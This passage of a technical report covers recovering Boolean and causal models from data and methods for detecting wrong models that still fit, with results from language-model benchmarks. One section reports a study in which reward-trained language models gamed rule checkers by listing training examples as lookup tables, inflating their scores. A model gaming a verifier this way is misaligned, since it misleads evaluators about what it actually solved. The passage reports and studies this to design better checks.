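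The main difference from the other studies is that Crayton gave the DeepSeek model the network's 1,218 weights. Claude had to infer a controller's program from what the controller happened to do. The weights, however, determine what the network will do after any sequence of moves, so the DeepSeek model had to work out that behaviour correctly but didn't have to guess about situations missing from the data.

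The problem would have been harder with behaviour alone, because Moore's theorem would have applied to the observed rounds. Crayton also tested a simple search program that could query the networks but not see their weights. Crayton told it how many states each machine had, but it still recovered only five of eight machines with 16 queries and needed 256 to recover all eight. Better query methods exist, so 256 is not a minimum.

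The strategies were also simple, and the 66 answers covered only eight different machines. Crayton didn't ask the language model to work from behaviour alone, so the study can't show how often the model would have produced a machine that fits the early rounds but fails later.

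## Boolean network models of gene and signalling data

Like Claude with the industrial controllers, a biologist studying how a cell controls its genes has recordings of what the system did but no program to read. A Boolean network is one of the simplest models for such recordings. Each gene or protein is either on (1) or off (0), and a rule gives its next state from the current states of some of the genes. In the standard version, all the genes update at once. Loops are allowed because each rule uses states from one step earlier.

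A network of n genes has 2^n states, and each state has exactly one successor. Every run therefore eventually returns to a state it has already visited and repeats from then on. The state or cycle where a run ends is called an attractor. Biologists often interpret attractors as cell types or as a cell's settled response to a change.

### Two rule sets and one observed run

Liang, Fuhrman and Somogyi (1998), in *REVEAL, A General Reverse Engineering Algorithm for Inference of Genetic Network Architectures*, use a network of three genes as their example:

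- next A = B
- next B = `(or A C)`
- next C = 1 if at least two of A, B and C are 1

Suppose this is the true system, and a rival model has the same rules for A and B but "next C = C". A biologist watches one run that starts with only A and C on. The states, written in the order ABC, are 101, 011 and 111, and the system then stays at 111. Both models reproduce this run exactly, because C and at least one other gene are on at every step. The biologist therefore can't tell from this run whether C needs another gene to be on in order to stay on.

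| Experiment | True rules | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 101 (observed) | 011, then 111 for good | 011, then 111 for good |
| Start at 110 | 111 for good | 110 for good |
| Knock out A, start at 001 | 010, then 000 for good | 011 for good |

Knocking out a gene is an intervention that holds it at 0. Without A, the true network shuts down, while the rival model predicts that B and C stay on indefinitely. Knocking out C would not distinguish the models, because it overrides the only rule on which they differ.

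Watching the first run for longer would not help either, because it never leaves 111, and it contains only three of the eight possible transitions. Seeing all eight takes four separate runs, starting at 000, 001, 101 and 110, because no other state leads to any of these.

### How REVEAL infers the rules

REVEAL looks for the smallest set of genes whose current states determine a given gene's next state. It uses Shannon entropy, a measure of how much a variable varies:

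H(X) = -Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the values of X, and p is the frequency of each value. The entropy is 0 if X never changes and 1 if X is on half the time. The mutual information between X and Y is the part of their entropy that they share:

M(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X, Y)

A set of inputs fully determines a gene's next state if their mutual information equals the entropy of that next state. REVEAL tries single genes first, then pairs, then triples. With all eight transitions of the example, it finds the following:

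| Gene | Entropy of next state | Best single input | Best pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 (B) | | |
| B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 (A and C) | |
| C | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Once it has the inputs, it reads each rule's truth table directly from the transitions.

On the single observed run, the same procedure would still identify B as the gene that controls A. But the next states of B and C are 1 in all three transitions, so those states have an entropy of 0 and every gene passes the test as an input to both.

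Liang and colleagues tested REVEAL on simulated networks of 50 genes, using transitions from randomly chosen states. Such a network has about 10^15 states, but 20 transitions were enough to identify every rule with one input, 60 for two inputs and 100 for three, in all 150 networks they tried. With fewer transitions, some genes had several sets of inputs that fitted, and the correct set was always among them.

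### Why the number of transitions grows with log n

*Identification of genetic networks from a small number of gene expression patterns* (1999) proved that if no gene has more than K inputs, the number of random transitions needed to identify a network of n genes grows only in proportion to log n.

The finite-class learning bound shows why a number of this order is enough. Two different rules with at most K inputs each involve at most 2K genes between them. If the starting states are uniformly random, all configurations of those genes are equally likely, so a wrong rule fails on at least one transition in 2^(2K). That gives ε = 1/2^(2K). There are at most C(n, K) × 2^(2^K) candidate rules for each gene, where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K genes out of n. To cover all n genes at once, δ has to be divided by n:

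m ≥ 2^(2K) × (ln C(n, K) + 2^K ln 2 + ln(n/δ))

With K fixed, only the first and last terms grow with n, and both grow logarithmically. For 100,000 genes with at most two inputs each and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 630 transitions. Ten times as many genes would add only about 110, but allowing a third input per gene would raise the bound to about 3,400. In the 1999 experiments, about 100 transitions were enough for 100,000 genes with two inputs. The bound is higher because it is calculated as if every wrong rule failed only once in sixteen transitions, and most fail far more often.

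The limit on inputs is essential because finding the inputs of a gene with many inputs takes exponentially many transitions, as Akutsu, Miyano and Kuhara (2000) point out in *Algorithms for Inferring Qualitative Models of Biological Networks*. To handle random noise, which is less of an obstacle, they modified the 1999 algorithm to keep any rule that fails on less than a set share of the transitions. With errors in 4 percent of the outputs, the number of transitions needed still grew with log n and was less than three times the number needed without noise.

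### Why measured time series fall short

The theorem requires starting states drawn uniformly at random, but in a biological time series the system itself produces every state after the first. Akutsu and colleagues warn, for a closely related model, that series from a single starting point are usually not enough because they may fall into an attractor. A hundred measurements of the three-gene run would still contain only three different transitions.

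Real genes don't all switch on and off at the same time, and their activity changes continuously. Researchers have to choose a threshold and a measuring interval to turn measurements into Boolean transitions. Noise or a badly chosen threshold can make the same state appear to have two different successors, and then no Boolean network fits the data. *On Learning Gene Regulatory Networks Under the Boolean Network Model* therefore separates the problem of finding networks consistent with the data from that of finding the best-fitting networks when the data may be inconsistent.

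### Listing every model that fits a signalling dataset

Many biologists disturb cells in different ways and measure the early response instead of collecting time series. *Exhaustively characterizing feasible logic models of a signaling network* (Guziolowski, Videla and colleagues, 2013) used data of this kind from a liver cancer cell line. The experimenters had stimulated the cells with various molecules, blocked particular proteins with drugs, and measured 15 proteins under 64 conditions.

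The researchers derived 130 possible links from a map of known influences between the proteins. Each link is a set of one or more inputs that together activate a protein. A model either includes a link or leaves it out, so there are 2^130, or about 10^39, possible models. The measurements were on a scale from 0 to 1 and the predictions were exactly 0 or 1, so no model could be expected to fit exactly. The researchers looked for the models with the lowest mean squared error and, among those, the smallest, where size is the total number of inputs to all links.

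They used answer set programming, in which the user describes what counts as a solution and a general solver searches for it. Unlike a random search, the solver can prove that no better model exists and can list every model that meets a condition.

Sixteen models tied for best, with an error of 0.0499. They arose from four independent choices between interchangeable pieces of wiring, and all predicted the same measurements under every combination of the available stimuli and drugs. Telling them apart would require disturbing or measuring additional proteins.

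Because the measurements contain errors, a slightly worse fit is not a good reason to reject a model. Guziolowski and colleagues therefore also accepted models with an error up to 10 percent above the lowest, provided they were no larger than the sixteen best-fitting models. This gave 11,700 models with 91 different input-output behaviours. For noisy data, this family takes the place of the set of models that fit every observation exactly. With a tolerance of 2 percent, it has only 192 models.

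The solver found all 11,700 models and their 91 behaviours in 70 seconds. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines its better models, found only 4,706 of the models and 51 of the behaviours in 1,000 runs averaging 1,000 seconds each. The 40 behaviours it missed fit the data within the same tolerance as those it found.

### Choosing experiments that separate the models

Guziolowski and colleagues calculated that separating all 91 behaviours would take at least seven new experiments. Videla, Konokotina and colleagues (2015), in *Designing Experiments to Discriminate Families of Logic Models*, turned this kind of calculation into a general method for choosing a batch of experiments:

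1. Find the smallest number of experiments that gives every pair of behaviours at least one difference in its predictions.
2. Among batches of that size, choose those with the largest total number of differences, so that noise is less likely to hide them.
3. Among those, choose the ones that use the fewest stimuli and then the fewest drugs.

In the three-gene example, either new experiment would satisfy the first step. Knocking out A would be the better choice under the second step, because the two models then reach different final states for both B and C, whereas starting at 110 gives different final states only for C.

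After each batch of experiments, the method adds the results to the data, fits the models again and designs another batch. If only one best-fitting behaviour remains, it widens the tolerance to look for others that fit almost as well.

Videla and colleagues first tested this on 100 simulated networks with noisy measurements. They began with 64 simple experiments that used at most one stimulus and one drug. Adding 10 well-chosen experiments reduced the models' error over all 16,384 possible experiments to the lowest achievable level. Adding 10 or even 16 randomly chosen experiments left the error much higher.

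The method's advantage over random choice in simulation did not appear on real liver-cell data. The method started with 12 experiments and chose more from 120 that had already been done. After 31 additions, the error on all 120 was 15 percent above the best achievable, and random choices did about as well. Videla and colleagues point out that this was a restricted test because the method could choose only from those 120. The runs on real data were also slow, and 36 percent of them reached a 48-hour time limit.

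The real data also showed that a good fit to simple experiments can be misleading. The initial models fitted their 12 single-stimulus experiments with an error of about 0.07. Once the data included combinations of stimuli and drugs, the lowest error rose to between 0.11 and 0.15. Even after fitting all 120 experiments, the researchers found 35,208 models within 0.2 percent of the lowest error. These models had 32 different behaviours, and distinguishing between those behaviours would take nine more experiments.

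### Language models and neural logic networks

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how hard it is to recover a Boolean network from part of its transitions. *SymbolBench* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 65 networks from a repository of biological models, with 30 transitions from varied starting states for each network. LogicGep, a genetic programming method, reached an accuracy of 95.2 percent on the data it was fitted to and 89.5 percent from new starting states. The best language model, Qwen2.5-14B, reached 67.1 and 65.5 percent. All the language models in the comparison were small and dated from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

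Liu and colleagues name limited observations as one source of error. Their example is a five-gene network from brain development, with 11 training transitions. The language model's F1, here computed on predicted gene states, was 0.571 in training and 0.087 from new starting states. One rule in its answer shows how missing data can hide an error. The true rule for the gene x3 was

`(and x3 x5 (not x2))`

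and the language model left out the condition on x2. The two versions differ only when x2, x3 and x5 are all on. In this network x2 can switch on only if x3 was off, and x3 can be on only if it was on before, so the network never produces a state with both on. Only a run that starts in such a state could expose the mistake.

But missing data can't explain the whole failure, because the answer didn't fit even the 11 transitions provided. LogicGep had the same amount of data as the language models and fitted it far better, so most of the gap between them came from the search. LogicGep's drop in accuracy on new starting states better indicates how much the data left undetermined. The theory of identification requires varied starting points, but Liu and colleagues suggest that separate transitions from many starting points are hard for a language model to read, because they don't form one continuous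 series with a visible trend.

Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, report much better results on four Boolean networks. Their neural network is built from AND and OR units. Training adjusts the weight of each input, and a final step rounds every weight to "required", "required to be off" or "ignored", which turns the network into readable rules. It predicted with over 97 percent accuracy on all four Boolean networks with 16 percent of the data, and made no errors and recovered the true rules with 40 percent.

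Percentages like these are hard to compare across networks because the number of transitions doubles with each gene. Sixteen percent is about 5 transitions for a five-gene network, 164 for ten genes and over 5,000 for fifteen. Success depends on how many different configurations of each gene's inputs the data contain, which is why REVEAL could succeed with 100 transitions out of 10^15. It also depends on the training method. Perreault and colleagues penalise large weights, which favours rules with few inputs, and their method searches for rules that fit instead of proposing them from a written list of transitions.

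Networks with perfect accuracy didn't always learn the intended rules. In a preliminary test on finished games of tic-tac-toe, one network learned that X wins if a diagonal has no O on it. This is true of every finished game, because a winning line of O's crosses both diagonals, and in a draw each diagonal must have an O or it would be all X's. The rule is false on an empty board, where neither diagonal has an O but X hasn't won.

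### Predicting with a family of models

When thousands of models fit the data, a biologist can look for what they have in common. In the 2013 study, 14 of the 130 links appeared in all 11,700 models and 59 appeared in none. The other 57 appeared in some, so the data did not settle whether those links operate in these cells. The models also gave the same prediction for every measured protein in 4,915 of the 16,384 possible experiments, or 30 percent. Guziolowski and colleagues call these the core predictions.

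However, the models in the family give different answers for the other 70 percent. Picking the best-fitting model would remove the ambiguity, but only 16 of the 11,700 models share its behaviour. The most common behaviour occurs in 3,126 models and the next in 2,090, and Guziolowski and colleagues argue that these two are more relevant. This is a good argument only if there is some reason to think the wirings are about equally plausible, since a behaviour can be common merely because there are many interchangeable ways to produce it in the map of known influences. One experiment would separate the best-fitting behaviour from the two most common ones, whereas separating all 91 behaviours would take seven.

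Agreement within the family is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its models all come from the same map. If the map lacks a real influence, every model lacks it, and they may all make the same wrong prediction. Guziolowski and colleagues also capped the models at 28 inputs for simplicity, and allowing one more would have added 51,480 models. They regard the extra links in these larger models as spurious, but the data alone don't rule those links out.

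## Methods for detecting a wrong model that fits

The solver in the liver-cell study could list every model that fitted. Someone who gets a single model from a language model or a synthesis tool may know that it fits all the training data, but not which other models also fit. Several methods can still expose a wrong model, but each needs different information and misses some errors.

### Listing the configurations that never appeared

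A coverage audit needs only the training data and a list of possible inputs for each rule. For each variable, the auditor lists the input configurations that never appear in the rows where no intervention set that variable. The auditor then marks the model's outputs for those configurations as having no direct support in the data.

For X5, the list would include 0000, 1100 and 1101, the three configurations where GPT-5.4's rule is wrong. When replay reached 0000 in the withheld world, the audited model would have returned "unsupported" instead of 0. The audit uses neither the true rule nor the withheld data, so this warning was available before the test.

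An unsupported value can also affect downstream variables. To check, the auditor can compute each downstream variable with X5 = 0 and again with X5 = 1. If the results match, the missing row doesn't affect that variable.

The warning doesn't mean that the answer is wrong, since an unsupported guess can be right by luck.

The audit fails if the list of inputs omits a true parent. In the earlier three-variable example, the true rule was B = A, A was 0 throughout training, and the candidate's rule for B always output 0. That rule has no parents, so an audit that lists only the candidate's parents finds nothing missing. If the auditor adds A to the list, the audit shows that training included no cases with A = 1.

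Listing every variable that could be a parent is safer, but nine possible parents have 512 configurations, and most datasets will miss many of them. Batzoglou compromised by checking small groups of earlier variables, usually three at a time, and counting how many patterns of values appeared in each group.

Full coverage of this kind can still leave large gaps. Suppose a rule has four possible inputs, P, Q, R and S, and the data contain only the eight configurations with an even number of 1s. Any three inputs then show all eight patterns, but half of the sixteen configurations are missing. In these rows S always equals `(xor P (xor Q R))`, so the data can't show whether the rule uses S or the other three inputs. Random rows would rarely be this regular, but a coverage score of 1 doesn't rule out such a gap.

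### Searching for a rival model

Another approach is to look for a second model that fits the same data, find an input on which the two differ, and run the real system on that input to see which is right. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) used this method in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* to work out what deliberately obscured programs do, including malicious ones. Counterexample-guided synthesis needs a way to check a candidate against a specification, but here the only specification was the obscured program itself, which was hard to analyse but easy to run.

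*Sciduction* (2012) describes the procedure:

1. Run the real system on one or more random inputs.
2. Find a program in the allowed language that fits all the results so far.
3. Look for a second program that also fits but gives a different output on some input.
4. If there is no such program, stop and return the first one.
5. Otherwise, run the real system on that input, add the result to the data and go back to step 2.

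The input found in step 3 is a separating test. Suppose a system has two on/off inputs, A and B, and the language contains six rules:

| Rule | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `(and A B)` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `(or A B)` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `(xor A B)` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `(iff A B)` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the true rule is `(xor A B)` and the first random input is 01, the search could go like this:

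| Comparison | Input tried | True output | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (random start) | 01 | 1 | B, `or`, `xor` |
| B against `or` | 10 | 1 | `or`, `xor` |
| `or` against `xor` | 11 | 0 | `xor` |

The search stops after three runs and returns the correct rule without trying the input 00. A coverage audit would mark 00 as unsupported, because only the choice of language determines its output.

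This is also the method's weakness. Suppose the true rule is "not both", which outputs 0 at 11 and 1 otherwise. The three runs would give the same results, and the search would again return `(xor A B)`, which is wrong at 00. *Sciduction* gives the general result that the procedure returns a correct program if the language can express the true one. Otherwise, the procedure may find no program that fits, or it may return a wrong program that matches all the observed runs.

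### How many tests the search needs

When outputs are 0 or 1, each separating test eliminates one of the two programs it compares, and often others too. With more possible outputs, it can eliminate both. A new test never repeats an old input, because all the remaining programs give the same outputs on the old ones. The example has four inputs, so at most four runs are possible.

The search doesn't always choose the best test. In the example, a teacher who knew the answer was `xor` could have identified it with 11 alone, since it is the only rule that outputs 0 there. The teaching dimension of a set of programs is the number of well-chosen examples needed to identify the hardest one. For these six rules it is three, because identifying `(and A B)` takes the results at 00, 01 and 10. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) proves that the teaching dimension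 is a lower bound on the number of counterexamples that counterexample-guided synthesis needs for a finite set of programs.

Realistic languages contain too many programs to list, so Jha and colleagues used an SMT solver, a tool that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, for steps 2 and 3. In one example, the procedure replaced an obscured program, a loop whose branches depended on several flags, with four lines that multiply a number by 45. These lines add the number to 4 times itself, then add that result to 8 times itself. The procedure took less than half a second, and *Sciduction* reports that such examples needed only a few rounds.

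If checking a program against a full specification is possible but takes a lot of computation, the search can also come first. Jha and Seshia point out that the check can then wait until only one program fits.

*CodeARC* (2025) is a benchmark in which language models try to reconstruct a hidden function. The model chooses inputs, sees the outputs and writes a candidate function. A testing tool then looks for inputs on which the candidate and the hidden function differ. This can reveal an error even if nobody has found a rival to the candidate, but the tool must be able to run the hidden function freely.

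### Separating tests for causal models

Distinguishing between causal models that fit the same data usually requires an intervention. If every variable is recorded, as in ReplaySCM, the search for such models can change one rule at a time. A model is train-exact when each rule fits the rows on which it is scored, so replacing one rule with another that fits the same rows gives another train-exact model, as long as the change doesn't create a cycle.

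A search that started from GPT-5.4's rule for X5 could find the true rule as a rival and show that the two predict different values of X5 when X3, X4, X6 and X7 are all 0. An experimenter would set those four variables to 0, observe X5 = 1 and discard GPT-5.4's rule. If the four parents were known and only three configurations were missing from the data, at most three such experiments would determine the whole truth table.

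The necessary intervention may not be possible in a real system. For example, no combination of the available stimuli and drugs could distinguish between the sixteen liver-cell models.

### Adding data to eliminate known rivals

In ReplaySCM, Batzoglou added worlds in two stages, which raised coverage to 1 and also provided a test of rival search. Each of the 100 systems had two versions, one that disclosed the causal order of the variables and one that hid it, and both received the added worlds.

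The first stage added three or four worlds per system, chosen to show as many missing patterns as possible. The second stage covered the remaining patterns and then targeted known rival models, which came from language models and from a conventional search program that had worked on the first-stage problems. Whenever a wrong model still fitted, Batzoglou added a world that contradicted it.

A second conventional program then ran 50 times on each problem with different random seeds. It combined a statistical structure-learning tool with an exact formula search. Batzoglou used the same method to eliminate the rivals it found. The withheld worlds stayed the same throughout, and no world added in the first stage used their interventions.

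| | Original | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean coverage | 0.8949 | 0.9815 | 1.0000 |
| Systems with full coverage | 2 | 42 | 100 |
| Systems with a known rival, order disclosed | 76 | 34 | 0 |
| Systems with a known rival, order hidden | 72 | 34 | 0 |
| Train-exact answers from language models | 415 | 318 | 328 |
| Of those, answers with a wrong rule | 202 (49%) | 67 (21%) | 0 |

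Because none of the 328 answers after the second stage had a wrong rule, all of them also passed every withheld world.

The number of train-exact answers also fell, so the remaining ones might have come from easier problems. The program that ran 50 times gives a better comparison for the first stage, because it fitted all 100 order-disclosed problems both before and after. Its wrong models fell from 38 to 18, which selection can't explain. The later fall to 0 is weaker evidence, because Batzoglou had chosen worlds specifically to eliminate that program's rivals.

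Extra coverage helped less in some cases. GPT-5.4 fitted 33 of the hidden-order problems both before and after the first stage, but the number it fitted with a wrong model fell only from 14 to 11.

The language models' result after the second stage is more informative than the elimination of known rivals, because the models answered the enlarged problems from scratch. GPT-5.4 fitted 53 of the order-disclosed problems, and none of those 53 rules was wrong. If the 53 were independent draws from similar problems, the rate of wrong models could still be as high as 5.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. Using all 328 answers would lower that limit to below 1 percent, but many of them concern the same systems.

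### Why a bounded search can't prove uniqueness

A search that finds no rival shows only that none exists among the models it examined. Before releasing the problems, Batzoglou searched for alternative rules of up to ten nodes, spending four seconds on each variable. That search would not have reached GPT-5.4's formula for X5, which has fifteen nodes in the form GPT-5.4 wrote. The later audit could eliminate only the rivals that the language models and search programs had proposed.

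For the largest systems, a complete search would certainly find more. ReplaySCM's systems have up to ten variables, so the last variable in the causal order can have nine possible parents, with 512 configurations. After the second stage, no problem had more than 23 training worlds of twelve rows each. That is at most 276 rows, so at least 236 configurations remain unseen.

Changing the true rule's output at any one of these configurations doesn't affect the fit. ReplaySCM's language can express the altered rule, although the formula may be long. An intervention that sets all nine variables to that configuration would distinguish the two rules. These systems therefore have rivals that the audit didn't find, and only a limit on the number of parents or the length of formulas could exclude them.

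The audit is still useful, because a language model is much less likely to return one of these altered rules than one of the shorter rivals. But the audit's result depends on how people or programs propose models, so a different search method could find rivals that it missed.

### Asking a language model for a rival

Batzoglou also tested whether language models could carry out step 3 of the rival search. Each language model received a valid causal model and the training data. It had to return a different causal model that fitted the same data, an intervention on one variable that would distinguish the two causal models, and root values for which their predictions differed.

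This was often much easier than finding a fitting model from the data alone:

| | Found a fitting model, order hidden | Built a rival and a test, order hidden | Found a fitting model, order disclosed | Built a rival and a test, order disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 84% | 58% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 95% | 37% | 92% |
| Grok 4 | 15% | 87% | 31% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 70% | 58% | 73% |

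For example, the model supplied in one of GPT-5.4's answers used `(xor X3 X8)` as the rule for both X1 and X2, and `(xor X1 X2)` as the rule for both X6 and X7.

GPT-5.4 changed only the rule for X6, to X6 = X7. Without interventions on X6 or X7, the two variables are always equal, so most data fit both rules equally well. To tell the rules apart, GPT-5.4 proposed setting X7 to 1. This leaves X1 and X2 equal, so the supplied model gives X6 = 0, while GPT-5.4's rule gives X6 = 1. On the original version of this problem, GPT-5.4 had reproduced only 44 percent of the training worlds.

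Nearly all of GPT-5.4's successful rivals changed a single rule. The supplied model already contained a complete set of rules that fit together, and finding such a set was the hard part. Every time GPT-5.4 found a valid rival, it also gave a valid test, so designing the test added little difficulty. When Batzoglou excluded rivals that came from GPT-5.4, its success rates were 83 percent with the order hidden and 96 percent with it disclosed, so it was not merely repeating its own earlier answers.

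This makes language models a practical source of rivals. A program can check whether a proposed rival fits the data and whether the test separates the models, so a bad proposal does little harm. But a failure to produce a rival is weak evidence that none exists. Batzoglou already knew of a rival for 71 of the 100 problems, and the scoring gave no credit for answering that there was none. The results therefore don't show whether a language model can recognise when only one model fits.

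### Renaming the objects

Some wrong answers fit because they list the training examples instead of giving a rule. An invariance test can catch these without any new observations. It changes the problem in a way that shouldn't affect a correct rule and checks whether the answer still works.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applied such a test to puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. A language model has to find a rule for the eastbound trains. Suppose train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. The answers "a train is eastbound if it has a red car" and "train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound" both give the right labels, but the second is a lookup table.

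The test gives every train and car a new name but keeps properties such as colour the same. If train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, the rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but the list fails because it doesn't mention t1 or t2. Helff and colleagues ran each answer on both the original and the renamed puzzle. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed only the original, which is a narrower definition than this report's definition of a shortcut solution.

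Some lists were harder to spot. GPT-5 gave one answer in the form of a general rule, but the rule counted a train as eastbound if it had one of several cars listed by name. Renaming also exposed this answer as a list.

### Where the listed answers came from

Helff and colleagues tested 16 models or settings on 1,000 puzzles across 20 difficulty levels. They found 40 of these listed answers in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, gave almost three quarters of them. The pattern is the same without GPT-5 Nano, with 4 in the easier levels and 128 in the harder ones.

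These answers can greatly inflate a score. On the hardest five levels, GPT-5 Nano found a rule that still held after renaming for only 3 percent of the puzzles. A checker that tested rules only on the original labels would have passed more than 75 percent of its answers.

All the listed answers came from models trained with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a model's answers and rewards the ones that pass. The eight models in the comparison trained without such rewards gave none. But Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and some models trained with verifiable rewards also gave no listed answers. These included two versions of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and GPT-5 Mini at its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5 Mini gave 32 listed answers at its medium setting and more than 80 at its highest.

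Helff and colleagues got stronger evidence about the cause by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned rewards for correct labels on the original puzzles, and the other for correct labels on renamed ones. During both runs, the researchers calculated the reward each checker would have given, with a maximum of 10.

In the first run, the two scores stayed close until about step 250. The score for original labels then kept rising while the score for renamed puzzles levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. Only the checker differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that rewarding correct labels alone can teach a model to list examples, and that a checker using renamed puzzles can prevent it.

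The evidence comes from one benchmark and one small model with a single run under each condition. The other models date from 2025 or earlier, so the counts may not describe newer ones. No replication appears to have been published yet. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines a related problem in science benchmarks, where models reach correct answers by invalid methods. It suggests the same cause, that rewarding the final answer favors guessing and checking over giving up, but it presents this as a conjecture and leaves a controlled training experiment to later work.

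### What renaming can't detect

Renaming detects only answers that depend on names. If every red car in a puzzle is also short, "a train is eastbound if it has a short car" passes both the original and renamed versions even if the true rule depends on colour. A lookup table can also pass if it identifies each training example by a full description of its cars instead of by name. GPT-5.4's rule for X5 would pass too. With the variables renamed in both the data and the formula, the formula would still fit every training row and still be wrong at 0000.

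The renaming test can also reject a correct rule if names carry information. For example, if a railway gave even numbers to its eastbound trains, a rule based on the numbers would be correct, but randomly renaming the trains would break it. The designer of an invariance test therefore has to know which changes would not affect the true mechanism's output.

### Comparison of the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it finds | A case it misses |
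|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage audit | Training data and a list of possible parents | Outputs that no observation supports | B depends on A, but A is not on the list |
| Rival search | A language that can express the true rule, and the ability to run chosen tests | A second fitting model and a test that separates the two | The true rule is "not both", but the language offers only the six rules in the example |
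| Counterexample audit | A collection of known rivals and a way to obtain new data | Worlds that eliminate those rivals | A rule that differs from the true one at a single unseen configuration of nine possible parents |
| Rival from a language model | A model that fits, and a program to check the proposal | A nearby rival, usually with one changed rule | A rival that the language model doesn't propose |
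| Renaming test | Names that have no bearing on the true rule | Answers that list named examples | "Has a short car", when every red car is short and colour is the real cause |

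## Whether the simplest fitting model is the right one

Someone who has two models that fit every training observation, but can't run another experiment, still has to choose between them. The usual advice is Occam's razor, which means choosing the simplest model, here the one with the smallest formula. This would have worked in the X5 problem, because the true rule is shorter than GPT-5.4's formula.

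### Why a short formula rarely fits by luck

The argument for choosing the shortest model is that there are few short formulas. If a rule can use any of nine variables, `not`, and two-input `and`, `or`, `xor` and `iff`, only 26,613 formulas have five nodes or fewer.

Suppose the outputs are coin tosses with no rule behind them. The probability that a given formula matches 20 rows with different configurations is 1/2^20, or about one in a million. The probability that any of the 26,613 formulas matches all 20 is at most 26,613/2^20, or about 2.5 percent, so luck is a poor explanation if a formula this short does fit. If formulas can be any length, a fit is not evidence against luck, because some formula always fits.

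| Largest size allowed | Candidates | Rows that keep the chance of a lucky fit below 5% | Rows the finite-class bound requires (ε = δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nodes | 351 formulas | 13 | 178 |
| 5 nodes | 26,613 formulas | 20 | 264 |
| 7 nodes | 2,600,811 formulas | 26 | 356 |
| no limit | 2^512 functions | no number is enough | 7,158 |

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in *Occam's Razor* (1987) that a learner doesn't need to find the shortest formula, as long as the size of the one it finds grows more slowly than the number of examples.

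The argument depends on the number of candidates, not their length. Any list of 26,613 functions fixed before anyone saw the data would give the same guarantee, even if each function took a page to write down. Limiting the length is a convenient way to fix a small list in advance. The argument gives no reason to expect the true rule to be short, and it applies only to new rows from the same source as the old ones.

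### Compact and bloated formulas in INDUCTION

Batzoglou (2026) tested whether shorter formulas do better on new cases, using *INDUCTION*, a separate benchmark from ReplaySCM. Each world in this benchmark is a set of 5 to 12 objects. Objects may have the properties P and Q, and two kinds of arrow, R and S, connect them. Labels mark the objects that belong to a hidden concept. A language model sees four to ten worlds and must write one logical formula that picks out exactly the marked objects in every world.

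In one problem, an object belonged to the concept if each of its S-arrows led to an object with an S-arrow to something with property Q. The reference formula, which generated the labels, has 15 nodes, and GPT-5.4 returned it. GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, returned a 70-node formula that combines several other conditions and also fits every world.

Batzoglou then generated five new worlds for each of the 375 problems and counted how often a fitting formula correctly labelled every object in a new world. The table shows six of the ten models in this comparison.

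| Model | At most one node longer than the reference | Longer than that |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 97.6% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.6% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Across all ten models, the formulas near the reference size matched 77.3 to 97.6 percent of new worlds, while the longer ones matched 6.7 to 73.3 percent. Both ends of the second range are based on very few formulas, six from Grok 4.1 Fast and three from Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2's figure is based on more than a hundred.

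The first column appears to include exact copies of the reference, which can't fail. Long formulas might also do badly because models write them for harder problems. To address both concerns, Batzoglou compared different models' answers to the same problem and left out exact copies. Compact formulas matched 86.9 percent of new worlds, while bloated ones (more than 25 nodes larger than the reference) matched 12.5 percent. The compact formula did better on 92 percent of these problems and worse on 3 percent.

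Someone with real data doesn't know the reference size, but can still compare the shortest available formula with the longest. The shortest led by 36 percentage points in that comparison, a smaller but still large advantage.

However, the benchmark's design favours short formulas. The references come from a library of about 200 short templates. The generator started with about 1,500 wrong formulas, many of them short, and accepted a new world only if it contradicted at least one that still fitted. It also discarded problems that a very simple formula could solve. The data therefore ruled out many short wrong answers, but no comparable filter removed wrong formulas with 70 nodes. Data not selected this way would probably leave more short wrong answers.

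Some short formulas still fit all the worlds shown but defined the wrong concept. In one easy problem, the correct concept covered objects with neither P nor Q that had an R-arrow to an object with P but not Q. Three models replaced the condition on R-arrows with "has an S-arrow to something". Their formulas have 12 or 13 nodes, while the reference formula has 20.

### When the data leave short rivals in place

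INDUCTION also has a contrastive task with 200 problems. Each problem has seven or eight positive worlds, where the formula must label every object correctly, and two or three negative worlds, where it must mislabel at least one. Formulas near the reference size matched only 7.2 to 16.7 percent of new positive worlds, depending on the model, while longer formulas matched 1.4 to 9.3 percent.

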